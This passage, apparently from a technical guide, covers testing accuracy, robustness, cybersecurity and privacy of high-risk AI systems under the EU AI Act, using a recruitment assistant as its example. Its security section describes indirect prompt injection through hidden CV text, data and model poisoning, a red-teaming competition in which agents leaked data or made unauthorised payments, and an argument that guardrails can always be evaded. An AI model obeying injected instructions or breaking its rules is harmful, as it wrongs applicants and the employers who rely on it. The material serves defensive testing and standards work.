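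Nolte and colleagues point out that "as possible" seems stricter than the "appropriate" level in the first paragraph. They resolve the conflict by treating "appropriate" as the general principle and "as resilient as possible" as its meaning for robustness. Under this reading, the provider still considers the system's purpose and the state of the art, balances robustness against the other requirements and may leave an acceptable residual risk. The reading is sensible, but with this balancing, "as possible" requires little more than "appropriate". A literal reading would be worse, since it would favour a useless assistant that withstood any fault by giving every applicant the same rank.

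They also make a smaller complaint about terminology. The Act's preamble uses the term "technical robustness", while its articles use only "robustness". The word "technical" may be left over from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. Without it, the term can also include organisational measures, which the fourth paragraph requires alongside technical ones. A rule that a recruiter reads every CV the assistant cannot open would then count towards robustness, and the vendor could test the rule by checking whether the damaged files reach the recruiter.

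Providers may also achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) gives the example of a system that helps police detect false crime reports. The provider runs it in several data centres so police stations can keep using it if one fails. An inspector could verify this by switching a centre off. However, extra copies do not protect against errors in the model, because every copy will misjudge the same report in the same way.

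A fail-safe plan makes the system stop or hand over to a person when it leaves its tested limits. AESIA also gives the example of a system that ranks employees for promotion, where missing data could lower someone's rank. The provider makes the system flag employees it has less information about than average, and adds an alternative ranking that estimates what is missing. To test the flagging, the provider could delete one appraisal from each of 100 complete files and count how many employees the system flags. The alternative ranking is harder to judge. If the missing appraisal was excellent, an estimate based on other employees will probably be too low.

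The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose an assistant that learns from hiring decisions starts out ranking men too high, so the employer interviews 90 men and 10 women. The employer hires a tenth of each group, so nine of the ten people hired are men. An assistant that learns only from successful applicants may then rank men even higher. The vendor can measure this effect by having the assistant rank a fixed set of CVs before and after each update, but the Act sets no limit on how much the rankings may change.

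The rule on feedback loops covers only systems that continue to learn, which Nolte and colleagues consider too narrow. A system whose model never changes can also alter its own inputs. If applicants find out which phrases the assistant ranks highly, they will copy them, and the phrases will stop distinguishing good applicants from bad ones. The general duty in the first paragraph arguably still applies, because a provider whose system becomes less accurate has to deal with the cause. AESIA also advises providers to treat periodic retraining as continued learning, which would extend the rule to a lot of commercial software.

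### A standard that became two

CEN and CENELEC planned to supply the detail for accuracy and robustness in one document, prEN 18229-2. Work began on 15 May 2025, according to an early German project record, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The comment period closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's record, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025).

The committee has since divided the series differently. Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight in ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229* (2025), but the draft listed in BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a British catalogue entry from May 2026, covers only logging. Part 2 now covers transparency. DIN's current record for Part 2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary is about transparency, and it lists a draft dated January 2027. That draft probably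 won't tell a vendor how to test robustness.

Accuracy has moved to Part 4 and robustness to Part 5. DIN opened its projects for both parts on 4 August 2026, and neither record listed a draft that month. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page on a European site that tracks standards work, describes Part 4 as requirements and guidance for accuracy in any sector. Because its scope is so wide, Part 4 is unlikely to contain an accuracy figure for recruitment.

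Parts 4 and 5 would have had to go out for public enquiry by early October 2026 for the Commission to cite them before the duties for Annex III systems begin in December 2027. This estimate is based on the pace of two other standards. The draft standard on risk management should take almost 11 months from public enquiry to publication, and EN 18286 reached the Official Journal about three months after publication. Meanwhile, vendors can take methods from the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks, though following it gives them no presumption of conformity.

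### Stability, sensitivity and relevance

Part 2 of that series, by ISO/IEC (2023), is about mathematical proof, and it distinguishes local from global robustness. Local robustness concerns one input and its neighbours. If f is the network, x the input, d a measure of distance and e the largest change under consideration, the network is locally robust at x when

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ e

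For example, a network that correctly labels a photograph as a car should give the same label to every version rotated by up to 5 degrees. A proof of this covers only that photograph. Global robustness covers all valid inputs, so somebody has to define which inputs are valid. This is feasible for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose inputs are meaningful quantities, but much harder for images, because individual pixels have no meaning on their own.

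Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes, and sensitivity is the extent to which it varies. A recruitment assistant needs some of each. Changing the font in a nurse's application should not change her rank, but deleting her nursing licence should lower it. A note in the standard contradicts its definition of sensitivity by describing a more sensitive network as less likely to respond to informative changes. A vendor that reports a good result for "sensitivity" should therefore also report what it measured.

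Relevance is the order of the inputs by their influence on the output. If a nurse's postcode affects her rank more than her licence does, something is wrong even if the rank is stable. Analysts can estimate these influences for one CV at a time, but the estimates may not hold for the next CV, and a person has to decide whether the influences are acceptable.

### Proving that nothing changes

To apply a formal method, the analyst describes the network mathematically, states the requirement in the same terms, and uses software to look for a proof. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

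A toy network can produce all three. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1, x₁ for an applicant's experience and x₂ for a skills test, and invites everyone who scores at least 0.3:

score = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂)

An applicant with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3 scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The vendor wants to know whether the applicant would still be invited after any change of up to e in each number.

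One technique, abstract interpretation, calculates with ranges instead of single values. When e is 0.05, the first term lies between 0.8 and 1.0 and the second between 0.2 and 0.4. The score is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the invitation is safe. This proves the result for infinitely many inputs without testing any of them.

When e is 0.1, the ranges grow to 0.7–1.1 and 0.1–0.5. The lowest score they allow is 0.2, so the method reaches no conclusion. The invitation is still safe, because the true minimum is 0.4. The first term is 0.7 only if x₁ is at its lowest, and the second is 0.5 only if x₁ is at its highest, so the two cannot happen together. When e is 0.2, the vendor can find a counterexample. If x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.1, the score is 0.2 and the applicant loses the invitation.

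When e is 0.05 or 0.1, x₁ is always larger than x₂ and the score equals 2x₂, so experience has no influence on it. A relevance check would reveal this, but the stability proof does not.

More exact software could settle the middle case by splitting the problem by whether each "max" returns zero or a positive number. Two units have four combinations, and 100 units have more than 10³⁰. Good software rules out most of them without examining each one, but ISO/IEC warns that formal methods can have trouble with large networks.

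### Sampling the changes

The alternative is to test a sample. BSI, the British standards body, says that testing every input would be ideal, but that there are too many inputs or no clear boundary around them. A draft of Part 3 of the series, which ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for comment in December, sets out statistical methods instead.

In one method, the tester compares performance under normal and abnormal conditions, as in the example with poor scans. In another, the tester makes a specific change and counts how often the system responds wrongly. For instance, the tester can swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors and check that the output stays the same, or add a positive phrase to a product review and check that the system does not rate the review as much more negative. A third group of methods estimates the probability that a random change will cause a failure, using techniques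 that search efficiently for rare failures.

ISO/IEC describes this third group as "not sound", meaning that it can find a counterexample but cannot guarantee that none exists. A test that finds no failures supports only an upper bound on the failure rate, and only for changes like those in the sample. Many statistical tests need only the system's inputs and outputs, though, and the effort they take depends mainly on how many runs the tester wants.

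The draft sets stricter planning rules than Article 15. The organisation must describe where it will use the system and which disturbances it expects. It must justify its thresholds and set them before the assessment. It must also test meaningful combinations of disturbances, such as a poor scan of a CV that also has typing errors. It may also test outside the intended conditions. For example, the developer of a speech system intended for the German spoken in Germany could test it on Austrian speakers and tell users how much worse it performs.

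The draft leaves a loophole, however, because an organisation that sets no threshold at the outset may set one during development, after measuring the system's baseline performance. A vendor that finds its assistant changes 7% of decisions could then set the limit at 8%. It would have to give reasons, but it would still meet the draft's requirement to fix the threshold before the formal assessment.

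### Why language models are harder

A vendor that builds its assistant on another company's language model often cannot inspect the model's internal values, so it cannot attempt a formal proof. Even with access, the model's size would be a serious obstacle. AESIA reports no suitable formal method for its employee promotion example, in which the provider combines statistical and empirical tests.

Text also has no obvious measure of distance. Replacing "managed" with "led" in a CV is a one-word change that barely affects the meaning. Adding "not" before "licensed" is also a one-word change, but it may make the applicant ineligible. ISO/IEC notes that there are infinitely many English sentences and suggests a maximum length as one way to describe the inputs, which makes the number finite but still enormous. The vendor could instead list permitted synonyms, but if 100 words in a CV have three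 alternatives each, there are about 10⁶⁰ versions. A proof would have to cover all of them, and a sample of any practical size would include only a tiny fraction of them.

Language models make sampling harder. Many of them choose their words partly at random, so the assistant may rank an unchanged CV differently on two runs. The vendor has to run each CV several times to separate that variation from the effect of changing the wording. When the assistant writes emails, there is no single correct output, so a person or another program must judge whether two differently worded emails mean the same thing. If the company behind the model replaces it, the old results may no longer apply.

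AESIA's police example includes what the guide calls an incomplete formal method. The provider builds a formula from how often certain words occur in true and false reports, then compares the formula's answers with the AI system's. The comparison may expose odd results, but it proves nothing about robustness, because a system could match the formula's answers on every report and still change its answer when someone rewords one.

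### Changing 5% of the words

For the same police system, AESIA also sets out a simple test of small changes in wording. The provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces 5% of the words in each with random words from a general Spanish list, and studies how the system responds. Stray words should not move a report into the other category, but the example sets no pass mark. AESIA is most concerned about true reports that the system classifies as false, because the police might then not handle them properly. AESIA calls this a sensitivity test, but in the terms of ISO/IEC 24029 it is mainly a stability test.

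To give an example with invented figures, the vendor of the recruitment assistant could take 100 CVs that the assistant correctly invites and 100 that it correctly rejects. The vendor makes ten versions of each CV, each with 20 of the 400 words replaced at random. The assistant rejects 60 of the 1,000 altered versions of the good CVs and invites 20 of the 1,000 altered versions of the weak ones. Its decision therefore changes for 80 of the 2,000 versions, or 4%.

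The assistant would pass a 5% limit set for all CVs together but fail a 5% limit set for each group, because the rate for good CVs is 6%. That 6% is also an average. If 45 of the 60 rejections come from six CVs, the assistant rejects those six people in three out of four versions and rarely rejects the other 94. The vendor should also run each unaltered CV ten times. If the assistant rejects the good ones in 20 of those 1,000 runs, chance could account for about a third of the 60 rejections.

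The main weakness of the procedure is that random replacements can alter the meaning. Suppose four of the 400 words are essential, such as those naming a nursing licence. The chance that 20 random replacements hit at least one of the four is about 19%. In those versions the applicant may no longer appear to have the licence, and rejecting the applicant may be correct. If almost no decisions change, that could even be a bad sign, because it might mean that licences hardly affect the ranking.

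A better test would leave the essential words alone and introduce synonyms and typing errors elsewhere. The vendor would then make a second set of CVs with only the licence removed, and count how often the decision failed to change. ISO/IEC recommends pairs like these, which differ only in the feature being tested, for some tests. An assistant that invited everyone would get a perfect score on the first set and fail every case in the second.

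### What NIST asks organisations to demonstrate

The NIST framework treats accuracy and robustness as parts of "valid and reliable". A valid system meets the requirements of its intended use, and a reliable one performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A "safe" system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions, so the recruitment assistant could be safe in this sense and still rank people badly.

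Several outcomes under "measure" concern evidence for these two characteristics. The organisation documents its test sets and metrics, and measures performance in conditions similar to actual use. It demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable, and records how far the results apply beyond the conditions of development. For safety, it demonstrates that the remaining risk is within its own tolerance and that the system can fail safely, especially beyond the limits of the system's knowledge. It also tracks how quickly it responds to failures. The outcome on validity therefore covers the hospital that uses an assistant tested only on office jobs. However, a vendor could satisfy it by writing "not tested on nurses" in the documentation, which helps the hospital only if it reads it.

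NIST has also begun to run tests itself. It launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July (NIST, 2026), with the evaluation period starting in August (NIST, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*). Companies and researchers volunteer models, and NIST runs them on data that it keeps secret, so developers cannot train on the test questions, a common cause of inflated benchmark scores. NIST plans to publish each score with its metric and a measure of uncertainty. Article 15(2) mentions metrology authorities as partners in developing benchmarks, and AITE is an American example of what such a body can do.

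AITE opened with only three tests and results from one model, and NIST has not said when it will expand to hundreds of tasks. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the first tests cover controlling quantum dots, assessing variants in the human genome and recognising events relevant to public safety. None of them resembles recruitment. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that users should not expect similar results on new data and tasks, and that a published score is not an endorsement. AITE has no pass mark, so a poor score would have no legal consequence for the vendor.

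### Whole systems and deliberate changes

AITE tests models, and the ISO/IEC 24029 series covers neural networks, but the AI Act regulates complete systems. Nolte and colleagues see the same mismatch in machine learning research and argue that providers must assess each component and then combine the results. Suppose the assistant's file reader handles 99% of CVs correctly, the model 98% and the email software 99.5%. If their errors are independent, the whole system handles about 96.5% of applicants correctly. But errors are often connected, since a model is more likely to misjudge a CV that the file reader has garbled. The vendor therefore also needs to test the whole chain, from the uploaded file to the email to the applicant.

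Nolte and colleagues also object to the AI Act's line between robustness and cybersecurity, which assigns accidental causes to robustness and deliberate ones to cybersecurity. The EU's older Cybersecurity Act covers both under "cybersecurity", and a certificate under that law can count as evidence of compliance with Article 15. This evidence counts only for the requirements the certificate covers, which partly limits the conflict. But the ISO/IEC draft on statistical testing puts resistance to malicious inputs under robustness, so a vendor that follows its terms may file evidence for the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement under robustness.

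The heading that a single CV falls under can depend on the applicant's intention. White text on a white background may be left over from a template, or it may be an instruction the applicant hid for the assistant. The vendor can use the same file to test for both. The failure rate is less informative for hidden instructions, because an applicant who wants to deceive the assistant chooses words deliberately and can keep trying until something works.

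## Testing security against attacks on AI systems

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. This very likely covers an applicant who hides instructions for the recruitment assistant in a CV, because the employer has authorised the applicant to upload a CV but not to manipulate the ranking. It is less clear whether the paragraph also covers a recruiter who plants the same text to help a friend, because the recruiter works for the deployer and may not be a third party. The distinction matters little to the vendor, since the same defences work against both.

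### The five problems in Article 15(5)

The European Commission's text of the article names five problems specific to AI. Each could affect the recruitment assistant.

| Problem | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone manipulates the training data | A former employee marks graduates of one college as successful hires in the records that the vendor trains on |
| Model poisoning | Someone manipulates a pre-trained component | The vendor downloads a language model that somebody has altered to favour CVs with a certain phrase |
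| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | Someone designs an input to make the model err | An applicant adds text that only the assistant will notice |
| Confidentiality attacks | Someone extracts information about the system or its data | A competitor submits thousands of CVs and uses the rankings to build a copy |
| Model flaws | The model has a weakness that an attacker could use | The model treats text inside a CV as an order from the employer |

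The list covers more than the paragraph's opening sentence, which concerns attempts to alter a system. It includes confidentiality attacks, even though a competitor who copies the assistant alters nothing. Confidentiality attacks also include the extraction of personal data, which raises separate privacy questions. Unlike the other four items, model flaws exist before anyone attacks, so the vendor has to look for them itself, even if no applicant has yet exploited one.

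Providers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these problems, but only "where appropriate". The measures must suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks". As with accuracy, the article does not specify how many attacks may succeed.

### From a paragraph to a procedure

The draft standard prEN 18282 turns the paragraph into a sequence of tasks. The version of May 2026, CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has a clause for each:

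1. Circumstances (clause 6): the provider describes how and where the system operates and which assets need protection. A binding annex covers assets specific to AI.
2. Vulnerabilities (clause 7): it identifies weaknesses in the system.
3. Threats (clause 8): it identifies attacks that could exploit them.
4. Risks (clause 9): it works out which of the resulting risks are relevant and which it can accept.
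5. Measures (clause 10): it selects and implements defences.
6. Tests (clause 11): it checks the defences against acceptance criteria.
7. Documentation (clause 12): it records all of this, including what deployers need to know.

Clause 10 follows the wording of the Act closely. Under each of the five problems, it has separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding, resolving and controlling, which makes 25 combinations. It uses "control" narrowly to mean a measure that limits or contains the consequences of an attack over time, while detection identifies an attack or attempted attack.

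The vendor could prevent poisoning of its hiring records by accepting records only from checked sources. It could detect poisoning by looking for sudden changes in who counts as a successful hire. It could respond by no longer using the latest model, and resolve the problem by removing the false records and retraining. To control the damage, it could release each new model to a few employers first, so that a poisoned one never reaches all of them at once.

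The testing clause covers confidentiality and resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs and the exploitation of models or algorithms. It also covers red-team testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. One subclause is about assumptions of what the attacker knows, and another is about "life cycle triggers", the points at which testing is due. The subclause on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page, which leaves little room for pass marks tailored to recruitment, credit and medical devices. According to its scope, the draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure achieves its goal.

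The draft also contains two definitions of risk. The one from the AI Act concerns harm, while the one adapted from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act concerns loss or disruption from an incident, with a note that refers to harm to an organisation. A vendor that used only the second definition could dismiss hidden instructions as trivial, because one wasted interview does the employer little harm. The draft reduces this danger by feeding its results into the risk management process under Article 9 of the AI Act, which takes harm to applicants into account.

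### What the draft leaves out

Conventional IT security is outside the scope of prEN 18282. If a thief uses a recruiter's stolen password to read the applicant database, the weakness has nothing to do with AI, and the draft refers the provider to ordinary security standards and practices. But the same thief could also use the password to change the hiring records and poison the next model. A vendor that met every clause of the draft could therefore still have an insecure assistant if its passwords were weak.

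A provider may also replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. Some flexibility is unavoidable. For example, a vendor that rents a language model from another company cannot inspect the model's training data for poisoning, so it might test the model's behaviour instead. But because the provider writes the justification, whoever checks it has to decide whether the technique was unattainable or only expensive.

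The draft states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that it "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". A successful attack therefore does not prove that the provider broke the rules. An authority would have to show that the defences were inadequate for the circumstances, and the provider's records of its risks and tests would probably be the main evidence.

CEN and CENELEC sent the draft to their members for public enquiry in May, and the German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), appeared on 15 May. StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, lists the standard under its draft number, prEN 18282. If it moves at the pace planned for the risk management standard, it would be published in spring 2027 and cited in the Official Journal that summer, a few months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. Clause numbers may change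 before then, and the German edition already numbers some subclauses on adversarial attacks differently from the Slovenian one.

### An international guide and another EU law

ISO/IEC 27090, the international counterpart, is a guide to security threats against AI systems. CEN/CENELEC took their definition of data poisoning from it and cited it in May 2026 as a draft international standard (DIS), the stage at which national bodies vote and comment. Like ISO/IEC 23894, it is guidance and offers no certificate, but a vendor can use it to find threats and defences. The European draft has no normative references (other documents that a user must apply), so it does not require anyone to follow ISO/IEC 27090.

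The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, offers a separate way to satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15. It sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which include most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Under its Article 12, a high-risk AI system that falls within its scope counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements on three conditions:

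- the product meets the essential security requirements in Part I of Annex I, such as protection against unauthorised access and a limited attack surface
- the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet Part II of the same annex
- the EU declaration of conformity, the manufacturer's formal statement that the product complies, demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires

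Under the third condition, a vendor can't rely only on encrypting its data and releasing security updates promptly. If its assistant still follows any instructions it finds in a CV, the vendor has not demonstrated the protection that Article 15 requires. According to the preamble to the AI Act, the risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act should also consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. The vendor mainly saves paperwork, because it can deal with cybersecurity under both laws together, but it still has to show accuracy and robustness separately.

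Not every vendor can use this route, because the Cyber Resilience Act generally leaves out software that customers use only as an online service, unless the service supports a covered product. A recruitment assistant would probably be covered if it were installed on the employer's computers, but might not be if it ran in a web browser. The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for Annex III systems.

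### NIST's vocabulary, profile and controls

NIST is addressing the same attacks in several documents, none of them final. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks and defences, SP 2400-102e2026, for comment until 18 December. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An analyst could describe the CV attack as an attack on a deployed language model by someone who wants to change a ranking, controls one file and knows little about the system.

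The new draft focuses on agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as email to carry out tasks. The previous edition dates from March 2025, according to the OECD policy database entry *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026). The new focus suits the recruitment assistant, which ranks people, sends emails and deletes records. NIST had asked the public about agents in a January notice in the Federal Register (2026), which listed data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks. Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in material that an AI system will later process, such as a web page or a CV.

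A taxonomy helps testers compare results. If one vendor reports "resistance to manipulation" and another "resistance to indirect prompt injection", a customer cannot tell whether the two vendors ran similar tests. NIST intends the taxonomy to inform other standards and practice guides, so its effect depends on who adopts the terms.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and thwarting attacks that use AI. An attack on the recruitment assistant falls under the first, and also under the third if the applicant uses a chatbot to write the hidden instructions.

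The planned control overlays would be the most specific of these documents. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls. "Control" here means any kind of safeguard, a much broader sense than in the European draft. According to NIST, an overlay selects and adapts these controls for a particular technology or use. It can also set values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities.

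An outline from January 2026 uses automated recruitment as one of its two examples. In the outline, NIST (2026) describes a system that scans CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed and learns from later interviews and hires. The controls it proposes include:

- least privilege (AC-06), which gives users, services and models only the access they need
- input validation (SI-10), with an option to accept only trusted sources and approved formats
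- output filtering (SI-15)
- detection of unauthorised commands (SI-03(08))
- penetration testing (CA-08)

Some of these controls fit recruitment badly. An employer that advertises a job cannot accept CVs only from trusted sources, because most applicants are strangers. It can restrict the format, for example by accepting only plain text. Words hidden in white lettering would then be visible to a recruiter who opened the file, but the model would still read them, so the restriction helps mainly if a recruiter checks the file.

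The outline covers predictive AI, which estimates an outcome such as a candidate's success. An assistant that uses a language model and acts on its own would also need the later volumes on generative AI and agents. NIST lets organisations combine the overlays. It assumes they already have a baseline of ordinary security controls, so the outline, like prEN 18282, leaves threats such as the stolen password to other rules.

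NIST planned to publish the first drafts by the end of June 2026 and the final series in 2027. It last updated the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, on 20 October to record the project's new name, and the newest document there is still the January outline. US federal agencies must select security controls from SP 800-53, so an overlay could influence their purchases of AI, but a private employer could ignore it.

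### Defending against a CV with hidden instructions

If an applicant for a nursing post adds invisible text to their CV telling the assistant to rank it first, the following provisions apply or would apply.

| Text | Relevant part | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Article 15(5), on inputs designed to cause a mistake and on model flaws | Law, but applies to this system from December 2027 |
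| prEN 18282 | Definition 3.2.20; measures in 10.3, 10.5 and 10.6; tests in 11.5 and 11.8 | Draft |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on threats to AI systems | Draft in May 2026; guidance only |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Article 12 and Annex I, if the assistant is in scope | Law, but its main duties apply from December 2027 |
| NIST taxonomy | Indirect prompt injection | Draft; voluntary |
| Cyber AI Profile | Focus area on securing AI systems | Preliminary draft; voluntary |
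| SP 800-53 overlays | AC-06, SI-10, SI-15, SI-03(08) and CA-08 | Outline |

Under CEN/CENELEC's definitions, the attack is an indirect prompt injection because the instructions arrive inside a document rather than being typed by the employer. It may also count as data poisoning, since the draft extends that term to data that a system uses or retrieves while running. For example, the assistant could store the CV and consult it months later for another vacancy. A vendor that assigned each attack to only one category might test the upload page but not the database.

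The vendor could start with prevention by converting each CV into an image and reading back only the text a person would see. This removes most invisible text but not an instruction in ordinary black type on page four. To detect hidden text, the vendor could compare the visible text with all the text in the file and flag any difference.

How the assistant handles a flagged CV matters because many flagged applicants may be honest. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants hide instructions in their CVs, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 3% of the 9,900 honest applicants, perhaps because their templates contain leftover text. That makes 297 honest applicants among 392 flagged, or about three in four. Rejecting every flagged CV would do more harm than the attack. A recruiter could review all 392 in about 13 hours, at two minutes each.

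If an attack succeeds before anyone notices, the employer has to rank all the applicants for that post again, and the vendor has to fix the vulnerability. Measures that limit the damage matter most if the hidden text contains an instruction to do something worse than rank an applicant highly, such as delete the other applicants' files. An assistant without permission to delete files cannot do so, however the instruction is worded. Permissions are also much easier to test than a filter, because an inspector can check them directly without having to imagine every possible wording.

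The assistant needs to delete records when their retention period ends, so the vendor cannot remove that ability without replacing it. A separate program that checks the date and never reads CVs could do the deleting. The email function is harder to separate because the assistant uses the contents of a CV to write to the applicant. Requiring a recruiter to approve each message would help, though a recruiter who approves 300 messages a day may stop reading them.

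### Testing against people who try again

The rule of three, by which 3,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, can mislead when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose the vendor tests 3,000 CVs containing hidden instructions taken from published attacks, and none works. This result covers only attacks like those. If an applicant then finds a new wording that works half the time and posts it online, the failure rate for attacks can rise from almost zero to 50% within days, even though the assistant has not changed.

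A large public competition measured how much persistence helps attackers. Zou and colleagues, including researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describe it in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). In 44 realistic scenarios, participants tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules, for example by revealing data or making unauthorised payments. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attacks succeeded.

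That is a success rate of about 3.3%. If every attempt had an independent 3.3% chance, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, so a rate that might look tolerable in a test report can still leave a system open to a persistent attacker. The real attempts were not independent, since people learn from failure, but the results fit this pattern. When the organisers ran a selection of strong attacks against 19 models, nearly all the agents broke their rules within 10 to 100 attempts in most of the situations tested. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

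Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, cites the competition as evidence of a near-perfect success rate for attacks on agents. That rate describes what persistent attackers achieve, while 3.3% is the success rate per attempt, so both descriptions are fair. A useful test report would give both figures and the number of attempts allowed.

The competition probably overstates the danger from a single job applicant. Its participants could see the result of each attempt and quickly try again, while an applicant may wait weeks for a reply and cannot be sure what caused it. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may resist attacks better. But an applicant can send CVs to many employers that use the same assistant, or practise on a similar model at home. The subclause in prEN 18282 on attacker knowledge therefore matters, because an assistant could pass a test limited to one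 attempt without feedback and still fail against someone who has practised on it with a free trial account.

### NIST's proof and one-off testing

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that, in its view, supports moving from one-off testing to continuous monitoring and updates. The proof, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, had been published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May. It concerns guardrails, the rules and filters that determine which prompts an AI system accepts. It adapts the work of Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that no consistent, finite set of rules of a certain kind can prove every true statement of arithmetic.

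Vassilev's argument uses a later version of Gödel's result, by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, that concerns the length of computer programs.

1. A policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. For a number n, consider the statement "every program that prints this prompt is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
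3. Suppose a checker, meaning a program that verifies proofs, could confirm the statement for even one of them. Somebody could then write a program that goes through every prompt and every possible proof until the checker confirms one, and prints that prompt.
4. This search program is short. If n is one million, writing n down takes only 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the total is 10,020.
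5. The program has now printed a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

Vassilev concludes that, for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it, and gives a second version of the theorem for real systems, which limit the length of prompts. NIST summarizes the conclusion by saying that "no finite set of guardrails" is "universally robust against adversarial prompts".

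That conclusion goes further than the five steps justify. The statement that no checker can confirm is about how long a program must be to print a prompt. A filter can block the prompt without knowing this, and the policy already blocks the prompts used in the argument. A filter that rejects everything is also a counterexample to the broad claim, because it lets no attack through. That filter is useless, but a recruitment form that accepts only ticked boxes and dates is useful and gives an attacker no place to write instructions.

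The claim is much more plausible for systems that accept free text and have to remain useful. Vassilev also gives practical reasons for it that do not depend on Gödel. Language is ambiguous, and an attacker can hide a request in a poem, a role play or a long, polite conversation. No organisation could test every prompt that a modern language model can accept. These points and the competition results together make a stronger case for continued testing than the theorem does.

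Testing is still worthwhile, even on Vassilev's reading of the proof. The proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works, and it does not show how many such prompts exist or how long the search would take. An update that blocks newly discovered attacks still makes the next one harder to find. Vassilev aims to make an attack require more resources than attackers have.

NIST recommends using red teams to find new attacks before real attackers do, continuously updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This is compatible with Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Passing a test before the first sale shows only that the assistant resisted the attacks tried on that date, so the vendor would need to repeat the test when it replaces the language model, gives the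 assistant a new tool or learns of a new attack.

A realistic acceptance criterion could specify how much effort by an attacker the system must withstand. For example, the vendor might require that five experienced testers, each with 40 hours and full knowledge of the filters, fail to get an unqualified applicant invited. Few applicants would spend 200 hours on one CV. A system that approves large loans would have to withstand far more hours of testing, because a successful attack would be worth more. The number of hours would also need regular review, since AI tools can make new attacks easier to find.

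The vendor can test recovery without finding a new attack. It can switch off the filter in a copy of the assistant, submit a CV containing instructions that are known to work, and record what the assistant changes, how long a recruiter takes to notice and whether the employer can restore the original ranking.

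## Testing privacy

A CV with hidden instructions could make the recruitment assistant include another applicant's medical history in its reply. The assistant could also disclose that history without an attack, and the harm to the applicant would be the same. The AI Act treats only the attack as a cybersecurity problem. Articles 9 to 15 explicitly require accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems, but they contain no general privacy requirement and address privacy only through rules on other subjects.

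### Where privacy appears in the AI Act

The Act leaves privacy mostly to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Under Article 2(7), the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR, apart from two articles that permit particular uses of personal data (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Three of the requirements for high-risk systems still concern privacy. Article 9 covers risks to fundamental rights, and the protection of personal data is one of those rights under EU law, so providers have to consider leaks in their risk management. Article 15(5) covers confidentiality attacks, for which prEN 18282 has a testing clause. Article 10 regulates the data that providers use to train, validate and test their systems.

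Article 10 is mainly about data quality. According to *Article 10 Data and data governance*, an online edition of the amended text, datasets must suit the system's purpose, adequately represent the people it will assess, and have as few errors and gaps as possible. The provider's data practices must also cover the origin of the data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. But the article does not specify which origins or purposes are acceptable. A set of 100,000 stolen CVs could be representative and free of errors, even though the vendor would break the GDPR by training on it.

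The two laws can also be hard to satisfy together. To stop the assistant from rejecting nurses with foreign diplomas, the vendor needs more of their CVs. Under the GDPR, it may collect only what it needs for that purpose, so it might keep the qualifications and work history but remove names, addresses and photographs.

### Sensitive data for detecting bias
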